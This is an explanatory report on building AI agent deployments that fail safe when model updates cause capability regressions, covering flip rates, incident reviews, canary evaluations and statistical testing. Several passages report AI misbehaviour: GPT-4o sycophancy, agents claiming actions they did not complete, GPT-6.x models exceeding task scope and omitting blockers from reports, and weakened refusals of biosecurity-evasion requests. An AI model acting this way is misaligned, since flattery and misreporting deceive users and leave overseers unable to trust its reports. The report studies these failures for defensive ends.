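# Designing agent deployments that fail safe when a model capability regresses

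## What is a capability regression, and what does it mean to fail safe?

A capability regression is a drop in an AI system's performance, after an update, on a kind of task it could do before. Regressions matter most in agents, which are AI systems that can take actions such as editing files, sending emails and paying bills. An agent depends on particular abilities of its language model, such as reading a scanned page or writing a correct database query, and a new version of the model can be worse at one of these even if it scores higher on average. Someone then has to notice the decline, and the agent has to end up in a state where the decline does little harm. In engineering, a system fails safe when its design brings it to such a state after a failure. For example, a railway signal fails safe if it shows red when its wire breaks.

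### What an agent consists of

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus software that equips the model with tools. Engineers call that software the harness. It supplies the model with prompts, tools, memory and permissions. The model on its own only turns input into output, and the harness makes it an agent by running a loop. The harness sends the model the task and the history so far, the model replies with a proposed action, and the harness performs the action and adds the result to the history. The loop repeats until the task ends. Tools are the operations available to the agent, such as a web search or a bank transfer. Permissions determine which tools the agent may use, on what, and whether a person must approve first.

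How well an agent works depends on both the model and the harness. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) cites WildClawBench, a benchmark that keeps the task and files constant but changes the harness, and the same task can then produce different results. A good new model may therefore do badly in an old harness. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) warns that harnesses encode assumptions about what a model cannot do, and that these go stale as models improve. Harnesses also encode assumptions, often unwritten, about what a model *can* do, and an update can make those false too.

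Here, a model update means any change to the system that answers the agent's calls. The most obvious case is new weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The provider may also change how the model is served, for instance by switching to a compressed version that runs on cheaper hardware, or change a default setting such as how long the model reasons before it answers. Rewording the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every task, also counts.

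### Counting what an update breaks

Suppose an agent's owner has 1,000 test tasks. The old version solves 900 of them and the new one 920, so the average rises by two points. Set side by side, the results might look like this:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 870 | 30 |
| **Old version wrong** | 50 | 50 |

The update fixed 50 tasks and broke 30. Each of the 30 is a negative flip, a single case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. The negative flip rate (NFR) is the share of the old version's successes that the update turned into failures:

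NFR = P(new wrong | old right) = 30/900 = 3.3%

Not all published rates use this denominator. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the measure for image classifiers, divides by all cases, which would give 3.0% here. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) does the same and adds negative flip impact, the proportion of the new version's errors that are negative flips. In the example it is 37.5%, because 30 of the 80 errors that users meet after the update are new.

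You can infer almost nothing about the flip rate from the average score. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared Qwen2.5 with its successor Qwen3, two small open models from Alibaba. On GSM8K, which contains school arithmetic problems, the new version scored 3.1 points higher but failed 31 of the 1,196 problems the old one had solved, a negative flip rate (NFR) of 2.6%. On MMLU-Pro, which contains hard multiple-choice questions, it scored a similar 2.1 points higher but failed 365 of the 1,245 questions the old one had answered correctly, an NFR of 29.3%.

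Not all of the 29.3% is lost ability, though. The old model answered only about four in ten of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, and some of those answers were presumably lucky guesses that a second guesser would miss. Flips also occur when ability hasn't changed. Yan and colleagues trained the same image network twice on the same data, from different random starting values. Both copies reached 78.3% accuracy, yet they differed on 10.4% of the images. If the differences split evenly, replacing one copy with the other breaks 5.2% of all cases without improving overall accuracy.

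Language models add another source of noise, because the same model can answer the same question differently each time. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) therefore asked each model version 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, ten times each, and counted a change only when it exceeded what the models' own variability would explain. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points from Meta's Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, but Llama 3.1 did reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. The changes clustered by subject, with physics getting worse while economics, law and psychology improved. This clustering distinguishes a capability regression from scattered changes in individual answers. The evidence is weaker for Cacioli's other pair, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, where law got worse but the total number of worsened questions was no larger than random shuffling of the version labels could produce. All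 of these models are small by current standards, so the rates may not carry over to the largest ones, but an average can hide offsetting gains and losses in a model of any size.

Going back to the old version is also an update, and it can turn correct answers into wrong ones. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines models that judge whether a document answers a search query. With one of the prompts it tests, moving from Llama 3 to 3.1 lost 6.7% of the correct judgements, while moving from 3.1 back to 3 lost 21.8%.

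### Failing safe, and why stopping may not be enough

In a hypothetical example with illustrative figures, an agent in a company's accounts-payable department reads 1,000 invoices a day, extracts the supplier, amount and bank account, and schedules the payments. Staff can cancel a payment until evening, when the bank sends the money. Before an update, the agent misreads 1% of the invoices, or 10 a day. Afterward it misreads 4%, or 40 a day, mostly scanned documents, even though the new model scores higher on general tests. The negative flip rate (NFR), the share of invoices that the old model read correctly and the new one misreads, is between 3.0% and 4.0%, depending on how many of the old errors the update fixed.

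A safe state is one the agent can stay in without causing serious harm, such as being halted with no task half done. A system fails safe if it moves to a safe state, or to a more limited but safer mode, when something it relies on stops working. For example, the invoice agent might stop scheduling payments and only prepare them for a clerk to approve. This limited mode is a fallback, meaning the safer behaviour, model or controller that takes over when the normal one is no longer trusted. A fail-operational system must instead keep working despite the fault. Aircraft flight controls have to be fail-operational because an aircraft can't safely stop in mid-air. For an office agent, failing safe is usually enough, and it is cheaper because a fail-operational design would need a second system that could do the whole job.

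But the safe state has to exist when the agent needs it. At noon, staff can put the invoice agent in a safe state by stopping it and cancelling every doubtful payment. By nine in the evening the money has left, so stopping the agent only prevents the next day's errors. Stopping it also leads to late fees and unpaid suppliers.

An interruption halfway through a task is worse. Say the agent asks the bank to schedule a payment of €8,000. The bank accepts, the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, and at that moment a monitor halts the agent. The log shows a timeout. Whoever picks up the task cannot tell whether the payment exists. Sending it again may pay the supplier twice, and leaving it alone may mean the supplier never gets paid. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, puts the problem formally. If *O*(*s*) is what the agent can observe when the world is in state *s*,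 then here

*O*(committed) = *O*(not committed),

while the two states require different actions. No policy that works from this observation alone can be right in both, however intelligent the model.

Tools can be designed to avoid this problem. The bank's interface can let the harness look up which payments exist, so that it can tell the two states apart. Or each request can carry a unique reference so that the bank ignores duplicates, which makes resending safe in either state. Wang tested such designs by injecting faults into tasks and changing only the interface that the agent saw. Interfaces with these protections cut duplicate actions by an average of 56.9 percentage points across three model families. Wang also scored a safe abort as correct where the task's rules called for one, whereas many benchmarks would record it as a failure.

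Undoing the work is another option, but it has limits. *Planarian* (2026) describes a harness that takes snapshots of the agent's local files and records, for each change to a remote service, a compensating action that would reverse it. Cancelling the €8,000 payment is a compensating action. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that compensation can itself fail, and for the invoice agent it fails at a set time every evening. It is also unwise to let the agent repair the damage unaided. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on web tasks in which users changed their instructions partway through, and even capable agents often kept acting on assumptions that no longer held.

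### Four mechanisms and two kinds of error

A canary evaluation is a fixed set of test tasks, run before an update and repeatedly after it, to give early warning of a lost capability. For the invoice agent, it could be a few hundred old invoices with known amounts, many of them scans. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends similar tests, which it calls regression evals. They use tasks that the agent already passes nearly every time, so that any decline stands out. The guide also advises checking the outcome rather than the agent's account of it, because an agent may report that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

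A competence check runs later, during a task, and tests whether the agent can do that task correctly. For example, it might test whether the line items on an invoice add up to the total that the agent read. Sometimes a verifier, a program or model separate from the agent, does the checking.

An agent abstains when, at the point of decision, it explicitly declines to act or answer and gives the reason, for instance that an account number is illegible.

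Escalation passes the decision or the whole task to a human. It can follow an abstention, a failed check or a bad canary result, and it works only if the human has the time and information to do better than the agent.

Any detection mechanism can raise a false alarm or miss a real fault. Cacioli's data show that both errors are common when a team runs each test question once per version. Judged against the repeated-sampling results for Llama, single runs missed 179 of 425 real changes (42%), and 83 of the 329 changes they flagged (25%) were not reliable changes.

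For the invoice agent, suppose a competence check flags 90% of misread invoices and 5% of correctly read ones. Before the update, it catches 9 of the 10 misreadings a day and raises about 50 false alarms. A clerk reviews 59 flagged invoices, most of them read correctly, and one wrong payment goes out. A stricter check would catch that one too but raise more false alarms. The right threshold depends on how much a clerk's time costs compared with a wrong payment.

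### The central difficulty

That calculation assumes that the check works as well after the update as before. It may not, because detecting a problem, deciding what to do about it, and stopping may all depend on the model that has just changed.

Suppose the check is to have the same model read the invoice again. The updated model misreads €1,100 on a faint scan as €7,100, makes the same mistake on the second reading, and confirms its figure. An instruction to abstain when unsure has no effect, because nothing in the model's output indicates doubt. If the harness relies on the model to call an "escalate" tool, an update that makes the model worse at following instructions also makes it less reliable at escalating. If the agent makes four times as many misreadings and the share that the check catches falls from 90% to 50%, the number that slip through rises from 1 a day to 20. The clerk sees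 68 flagged invoices instead of 59, an increase that looks like ordinary daily variation.

Real models can behave this way. In one of Sheng and Lu's coding tests, the new model's confidence was worse than chance at identifying its own flips, though there were only 17 of them. Wang found that some protections depend on the model much more than others do. All three model families benefited from durable records of what the agent had already done and from calls it could resume after an interruption, but the benefit of giving the agent a way to verify its results varied strongly between families.

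Moving the monitor outside the model only partly helps, because the monitor is usually tuned to the old model's behaviour. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a monitor that compares an agent's reasoning with a stored baseline, but concedes that a new model version can make the baseline meaningless. The monitor then raises false alarms or, worse, gives a false sense of coverage. The paper proposes suspending the agent immediately and building a new baseline before the agent resumes work, but this requires someone to know that the provider has changed the model.

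## How do updates make deployed agents worse?

A company that runs an agent usually rents the model inside it, and often the harness too. Many changes that can weaken the agent therefore happen on someone else's computers, and whether the company can see a change depends on where it happens.

| Where the change occurs | Who can see it | Who usually cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, and customers if the version name changes | Customers, if the name stays the same |
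| Serving software, which runs the model on the provider's chips | The provider's infrastructure engineers | Customers |
| Routing of requests between models or servers | The provider, in its request logs | Customers, who don't know which server answered |
| Harness | Whoever builds it | Buyers of a finished product, who see a new version number at most |
| System prompt | Whoever writes it | Users of a finished product |
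| Default settings | The vendor, and customers who read its notices | Customers who never chose a value themselves |

Customers can avoid some of these changes by requesting a fixed version of the weights, or by setting the reasoning effort themselves so that a new default doesn't apply. Neither step protects against a fault in the serving software. Researchers who repeatedly query live services have also found changes that no provider announced.

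Some agents also change without any release. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that update their own memory, tools, skills or workflows from experience, and reports that experience from harmless tasks can make them less safe. The invoice agent might store a rule about one supplier's discount and later apply it to every supplier. The model's version number would stay the same, so only a log of the agent's stored rules would show when it added this one.

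### Three changes to Claude Code

From early March 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reported that it was getting worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the model weights. The changes affected Claude Code and two related products, but not customers who called the models directly from their own software.

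On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium. At high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results much faster on most tasks, so the company accepted what it expected to be a small loss in quality. It told users through a notice in the program. When they complained, Anthropic first made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default. On 7 April it reverted the change.

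An update to Claude Code on 26 March introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning. Claude Code normally keeps this reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic wanted to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to make resuming cheaper. But the software kept deleting it on every later turn, leaving only the latest block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step was deleted. The agent kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

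The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and the staff's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had sat idle for an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce, and one suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even in the builds meant for the public. Anthropic later reran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change. Given all the relevant code, the reviewer found the bug with the newer model Opus 4.7, but not with Opus 4.6.

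Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, tends to write more than its predecessor, so Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each and used a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed that the word limits caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

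The three changes were in effect for 34, 15 and 4 days. Almost seven weeks passed between the first change and the last repair, although Anthropic was already looking into complaints in early March. The repairs were simple, but diagnosis was slow because each change affected a different group of users on a different schedule, and the complaints at first looked like the usual variation in feedback. Neither internal use nor the existing evaluations reproduced the problems. Anthropic says it was able to find them because users sent feedback and reproducible examples.

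Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to apply changes meant for one model only to that model. Changes that might reduce quality will roll out gradually after a waiting period, and more staff will use the exact public version. These controls might well have caught the length limit. They would have been less likely to stop the change in reasoning effort, because Anthropic had measured the resulting loss in advance and misjudged how much users would mind.

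### The same weights on faulty servers

An agent can get worse even when nobody has changed its weights, prompt or harness. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes faults in the company's servers. From 5 August 2025, its systems sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change made this more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers.

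Even a 0.8% misrouting rate could be serious for an agent, which may call the model dozens of times in one task. If the system routed each call independently, a task with 50 calls would reach a wrong server at least once with probability 1 − 0.992⁵⁰, or 33%. But the routing was "sticky", so follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first. Some users therefore got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing, and their reports contradicted each other.

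Two more faults began in late August. One occasionally made the model produce tokens (the word fragments in which it writes) that didn't belong, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The other affected how the software picks the next token. The software first finds the most probable candidates, but it did parts of this calculation with 16-bit numbers and other parts with 32-bit numbers, which could produce different rankings. As a result, it sometimes dropped the most probable token. Anthropic had worked around this in December 2024. In August 2025 it corrected the number formats and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. The search for probable tokens now sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests, so the same prompt could work once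 and fail the next time.

Anthropic deployed the first fix for the misrouting after 30 days, and dealt with the other faults within one to three weeks. Its usual process includes canary releases, which give a change to a small group first. It had also run benchmarks, but they didn't show the decline, partly because the model often recovers from an isolated mistake. Recovery doesn't help much when the mistake is irreversible, as with a payment that the bank has already sent. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations, especially those that users hadn't submitted as feedback.

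Anthropic responded with evaluations that better distinguish working from broken servers, and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. If these evaluations call the model directly, they can't reveal a fault in the harness, such as the one that deleted reasoning in March 2026.

### How training causes losses

New weights can be worse at an old task because all of a model's abilities share the same weights. Training adjusts the weights θ in small steps that reduce the error *L*ₙₑᵥᵥ on the new examples. To a first approximation, one step of size η changes the error on an old task by

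Δ*L*ₒₗ𝒹 ≈ −η (∇*L*ₒₗ𝒹 · ∇*L*ₙₑᵥᵥ),

where each gradient ∇*L* is the direction in weight space in which that error grows fastest. If the two gradients point in similar directions, practice on the new examples also helps the old task. If they point in opposing directions, the product is negative and the old error rises. Researchers call this forgetting. Nothing in the procedure prevents it unless the developer includes the old task in the training data or otherwise penalises the loss.

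The choice of reward can also make a model worse. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a version of GPT-4o that flattered them, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One was a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). An agent with this fault would be less likely to question a mistaken instruction.

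The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tries the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because its test results were good. By Sunday 27 April the sycophancy was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about a day. Diagnosing the problem took three days rather than weeks, presumably because all users had the new version and could see the fault in ordinary conversation. OpenAI has since said it will block releases over behavioural problems even when the metrics look good.

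In other cases the ability survives and only the form of the output changes. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of the model's programs that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, and its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the test counted the formatting marks that the June version had begun to put around its code as part of the program. They also argued that accuracy on prime numbers fell because the model's habitual guess had changed, from calling nearly every number prime in March to calling nearly every number composite in June.

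A change in output format can still stop an agent completely if its harness expects bare code. The owner can fix that with a few lines in the harness, but a lost skill requires retraining or another model.

A limit on answer length can also make a newer model score lower than its predecessor. In *Beyond Learning*, Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) gave 50 mathematics problems to Phi-3 and its successor Phi-3.5, two small models from Microsoft. With a limit of 128 tokens per answer, the newer model solved 16% and the older one 30%. With 512 tokens, the newer model led by 40% to 36%. Phi-3.5 probably writes more before it reaches its answer and runs out of tokens under the lower limit, although its lead at 512 tokens is only two problems. An operator who caps answer length to save money could therefore suffer a regression that the developer, testing without the cap, would never see.

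### Training a new model to keep old successes

Developers can train specifically against negative flips. Yan and colleagues, who introduced the measure, proposed a method called focal distillation, in which the new model learns from the correct labels and also imitates the old model, especially where the old model was right. For each example, training minimises

error on the correct label + (α + β*c*) · *D*(new, old),

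where *D* measures how far the two models' outputs differ, and *c* is 1 if the old model was right and 0 if it was wrong. The constant α sets how closely the new model follows the old one everywhere, and β adds weight where there is a success to preserve. Too much imitation would leave the new model little room to improve.

Echterhoff and colleagues at Apple applied the approach to language models in *MUSCLE* (2024). They trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the new model, to learn from both the old and new versions. This cut negative flips by about 40% in the best case, an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2.

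*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates given examples, with reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and training reinforces the good ones. When both methods reached the same skill on a new task, reinforcement learning had caused less forgetting. How much the model forgot depended on how far its output probabilities on the new task had moved from those of the original model. As the GPT-4o case shows, though, reinforcement learning protects little if the reward favours the wrong behaviour.

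Yoon and colleagues tried to repair a regression without training. They ran both Phi models on the same problems, found the layers whose average activity differed most, and copied those layers from the better model into the worse one. At the 128-token limit, copying 64 layers raised Phi-3.5's score from 16% to 26%, 71% of the way to Phi-3's score. The method needs two models with matching internal structure, and the evidence for it is weak. The reported gains come from the best of five settings on the same 50 problems, and in one case a "recovery" of 300% meant the model solved six problems instead of three. The copied layers may also have restored Phi-3's shorter answers rather than its mathematical ability.

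A company that rents a closed model can't use any of these methods, because they require access to the weights. The developer can, but it will preserve successes on its own examples, which may not include faint scans of invoices.

### When the agent reports fewer obstacles

A regression is especially dangerous when it affects what the agent reports about its own work. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 on safety grounds. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which covered staying within the authorised scope of a task and reporting the actions taken. The tests caught the regression before the public could use the model.

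The next version, GPT-6.2, did reach the public, in November 2026, with a milder form of the problem. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests both new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this in a section called "Blocker Deception". The models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests, so an overall score would hardly have shown the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubts that the similar scores are reassuring, because he expects models to get better at recognising tests and the tests to become more misleading.

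Many fail-safe designs depend on these reports. If the invoice agent can't open a supplier's attachment, it should say so, and a clerk should take over. If it instead takes the amount from the covering email and reports the payment as scheduled, it won't trigger any rule that depends on a reported obstacle. The clerk then receives fewer escalations than before the update, which looks like an improvement. Models can also get worse at abstaining from one generation to the next, which makes escalation counts misleading in the same way.

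OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. A company that calls the same model from its own harness doesn't get those instructions, so it would have to add something similar and check that it works there. A later edit to the prompt can also have unintended effects, as happened with Claude Code.

One safeguard can also hide the loss of another. In late October 2026, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with requests for help evading the screening meant to prevent biological misuse. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that the model rarely refused when OpenAI's separate filters were off, whereas earlier models had refused under the same conditions. With all the production safeguards on, every variant refused, so tests of the complete system did not reveal the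 fault. SecureBio reported it within four days of gaining access, and OpenAI supplied a corrected variant before release. Similarly, if a strict payment limit stops most of an agent's bad transfers, its owner may not notice that the model's judgement has deteriorated until a bad transfer falls below the limit.

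## How should canary evaluations be built so that a lost capability shows?

To learn whether the model's own judgement has worsened, the owner of the invoice agent must test the new version with the payment limit switched off, in a copy of the system where no money can move. A canary evaluation does this with a fixed set of tasks whose right answers the owner knows. Owners can also try an update on real work through a shadow run or a canary release, but neither replaces a test with known answers.

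### Canary evaluations, shadow runs and canary releases

Because the tasks in a canary evaluation stay the same, a change in the score comes from the update or from chance. The owner can run the evaluation before release without harming anyone. It doesn't test situations that nobody thought to include.

In a shadow run, the harness sends each real request to both versions but carries out only the old version's actions. This tests the new version on current invoices, including layouts missing from the test set. The right answers aren't known yet, so when the versions disagree, a clerk must work out which was right. A shadow run doesn't reveal errors when both versions misread an invoice in the same way. It also can't fully test long tasks. If the old version looks up the supplier's order and the new one would have looked up the contract, the harness never retrieves the contract, so nobody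 learns what the new version would have done with it.

A canary release gives the new version a small share of the real work, so it also shows how the agent's actions affect banks, suppliers and staff. The Amazon Web Services guide *Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* advises starting at 5–10% of traffic. It also advises marking one version as known to be good and rolling back to it if something goes wrong, because the most recent version may be an hour old and unproven. If the updated invoice agent handles 5% of the 1,000 daily invoices, it misreads two a day instead of 40. But it needs four days to process 200 invoices, by which time it has misread about eight, and someone has to check all 200 to find the errors.

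It makes sense to use the methods in that order, since each exposes the company to more risk than the one before.

### Choosing the tasks

The owner should start by listing the capabilities the agent relies on. The harness's logs are a good source, because the owner can go through each kind of tool call from the past month and ask what the model had to do correctly for it to succeed. For the invoice agent, the list would include reading scans, matching an invoice to an order, spotting duplicates and writing a valid request to the bank. It should also include stopping when an account number is illegible and reporting an attachment that won't open.

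Each capability then needs its own tasks and its own pass mark, since an average can hide a loss. Part of the list might look like this, with illustrative figures:

| Capability | Test tasks | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Reading amounts on scans | 198 old scans | At most 4 misread |
| Stopping when the account number is illegible | 59 invoices with the number blurred | No payment attempted |
| Continuing when the number is legible | The same 59 invoices, unblurred | At most 3 needless stops |
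| Reporting an attachment that won't open | 59 emails with damaged files | Every obstacle reported |

The evaluation should include both blurred and unblurred invoices, because an agent that stopped at every invoice would pass a test with only blurred ones. The grader should also check the log of actions, not just the agent's report. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly calls for measuring constraint violations along the way as well as final results.

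The test uses 59 illegible invoices because an agent that wrongly pays 5% of such invoices has a 4.8% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of handling all 59 without a mistake. A clean result therefore rules out a failure rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. But an agent that fails only 1% of the time would still miss this pass mark in 45% of tests, so an owner who can accept a 1% failure rate needs more tasks and a pass mark that allows a few failures.

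The difficulty of the tasks also matters. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) recommend removing tasks whose results are unlikely to change, because they cost money to run and don't help detect a decline. They ran a small Llama model ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, with some randomness in its answers, and 5,604 questions gave the same result every time. Dropping these questions nearly halved the test, but the rest still captured 86% and 89% of the changed results when the team compared the model with two compressed versions of itself.

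Well-known public tests can be nearly useless for current models for the same reason. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) screened eleven of them on three recent OpenAI models, looking for questions that at least one model answered correctly between 10% and 90% of the time. Only two of the 30 questions sampled from MMLU-Pro met that criterion.

An owner who doesn't know what an update has changed should keep some easy tasks in the canary set. A compressed copy of a model differs only slightly from the original, whereas new weights or a broken harness can cause failures on tasks that never failed before. Cacioli looked at 187 questions that Llama 3 had answered correctly in at least eight of ten runs, excluding those that both Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 always got right. Llama 3.1 did reliably worse on 105 of them and reliably better on none.

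Part of that decline is probably a selection effect. A question can reach the top group because the old model was lucky in those ten runs, and its score then tends to fall in later runs. The same thing happens when an owner builds a test from tasks that the agent has just passed. The owner can avoid this by choosing the tasks with one set of runs and measuring the old version's success rate with another.

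### Keeping tasks private and fresh

If the canary tasks become public, a later model may be trained on them and reproduce the answers without having the skill. The owner should therefore write most of the tasks from its own records and keep them off the internet. Testing a rented model still sends the tasks to the provider, so the contract should bar the provider from using them in training.

Even private tasks go out of date as suppliers change their invoices. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a conceptual paper on deploying language models, proposes testing each update on both a persistent set and a fresh one. The persistent set allows comparison over time, while the fresh set shows how the agent copes with new conditions. A new version's score on fresh tasks means little without the old version's score on the same tasks. Because providers eventually withdraw old versions, the owner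 should run the current version on each new batch straight away and store its full answers.

### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

In the example from the start of this report, an update fixed 50 of 1,000 tasks and broke 30, so a test of the whole set finds no decline. If 100 of those tasks are scanned invoices, and the update broke 14 of them and fixed 2, a separate test of the invoices can check whether chance could explain that loss.

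McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the tasks whose result changed. Let *b* be the number that the update broke and *c* the number that it fixed. If the two versions are equally good, each change is as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability of at least *b* heads in *b* + *c* tosses:

p = P(*X* ≥ *b*), where *X* ~ Binomial(*b* + *c*, ½).

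For the scans, this is the probability of 14 or more heads in 16 tosses of a fair coin, which is (120 + 16 + 1)/65,536, or about 0.2%. Chance is a poor explanation for this result, so the owner should hold back the update even though the overall score rose by two points.

Kübler and colleagues at Amazon recommend this one-sided version. They show that treating the two scores as independent wastes information, because both model versions answered the same questions. If each model version gets half the questions right and 10% of results change between them, assuming independence makes the uncertainty look about 2.2 times larger than it is, so real declines can be mistaken for noise.

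The test also correctly reported no decline in models known to be unchanged, even though their results varied between runs. Small rounding errors changed 1.3% of results when the same Llama model was rerun with identical settings, and up to 2.8% on different hardware or serving software. The test did flag a version that stored its intermediate results less precisely and lost 0.79 points of accuracy. On a larger model it detected a loss of 0.3 points, but that took 20,282 questions, far more than most companies could write for one agent.

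### How many tasks are enough?

Suppose the owner knows from months of checks that the old version misreads 1% of invoices and wants to detect a rise to 4%. The test should raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time and catch the rise 90% of the time. The usual formula, which approximates the number of errors by a normal distribution, gives

*n* = [(1.645·√(0.01 × 0.99) + 1.282·√(0.04 × 0.96)) / (0.04 − 0.01)]² ≈ 191.

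The values 1.645 and 1.282 correspond to the 5% false alarm rate and the 90% detection rate. The approximation is a little optimistic because a healthy agent would average only about two errors. Under the exact binomial distribution, a test of 191 invoices with an alarm at five misreadings would catch the rise 88% of the time. The smallest test that meets both targets has 198 invoices, again with an alarm at five, which gives the first pass mark in the table.

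If the owner doesn't know the old error rate and has to measure it on the same tasks, McNemar's test needs more tasks. Kübler and colleagues' formula gives about 285 invoices if the update fixes none of the old errors and about 475 if it fixes them all. The second number is higher because the fixes partly offset the new errors.

When agents run long tasks, cost quickly becomes the main constraint. Bhardwaj (2026) estimates in *AgentAssay* that detecting a ten-point drop takes about 100 runs per scenario. With 50 scenarios and $5 to $15 per run, a single check would cost $25,000 to $75,000.

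An evaluation can use fewer runs if it stops as soon as the evidence is clear. Bhardwaj adapts the sequential probability ratio test, which keeps a running score of how much better one hypothesis explains the results than the other. For the invoice agent, the score starts at 1, and each misreading multiplies it by 0.04/0.01 = 4 and each correct reading by 0.96/0.99 = 0.97. The owner rejects the update if the score reaches 18 and accepts it if the score falls to 0.105. These limits follow from the error rates chosen for the test. Three misreadings among the first 44 invoices are enough to reject the update, and 74 correct readings in a row are enough to accept it. On average, the test needs roughly 90 invoices if the agent's error rate has risen to 4% and 120 if it is still 1%, instead of 198. In Bhardwaj's experiments with three kinds of agent, the method cut the number of runs by 78%.

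Bhardwaj also argues for a third verdict besides pass and fail, "inconclusive", for when the runs don't give enough evidence for either. The owner has to decide in advance how to treat an inconclusive result. If the capability can trigger an irreversible payment, it is safer to count that result as a failure until more runs are in.

### Testing twenty capabilities at once

If the owner tests 20 capabilities separately, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Most harmless updates would fail at least one test, and staff would soon ignore the alarms.

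The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% equally among the 20 tests, so each gets 0.25%. The scans in the earlier example, with a p-value of 0.2%, would just meet this threshold. But the stricter threshold requires more tasks: catching a rise from 1% to 4% as reliably as before takes about 380 tasks per capability instead of 198, or about 7,700 for all 20.

Repeating only the tests that raised an alarm, using fresh tasks, requires less testing. A healthy capability fails twice in a row with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, which keeps the overall risk of a false alarm near 5%. A harmless update usually requires only about 200 more tasks. But a real decline must also show up twice, so the detection rate falls from 90% to 81%.

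Kübler and colleagues compare three ways to combine many tests into one decision. Pooling all the tasks works best when a decline is spread across them. Comparing the largest single drop with simulations of how large it would be by chance works best when only one capability has declined. Fisher's method, which combines the separate p-values, lies between the two. The largest-drop test is the most useful for an agent that could lose one ability while its average rises.

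### Running each task more than once

Cacioli ran small models repeatedly and showed how much a single run per question misses. Xu and Wu found the same with much larger models. They gave GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 tasks in science and other academic subjects, mathematics and instruction following, and ran each task 50 times per model. They counted a task as reliably worse if its success rate fell by at least 20 points and chance couldn't explain the fall. In the six comparisons where the average score rose, 4.4% to 8.3% of the tasks were reliably worse.

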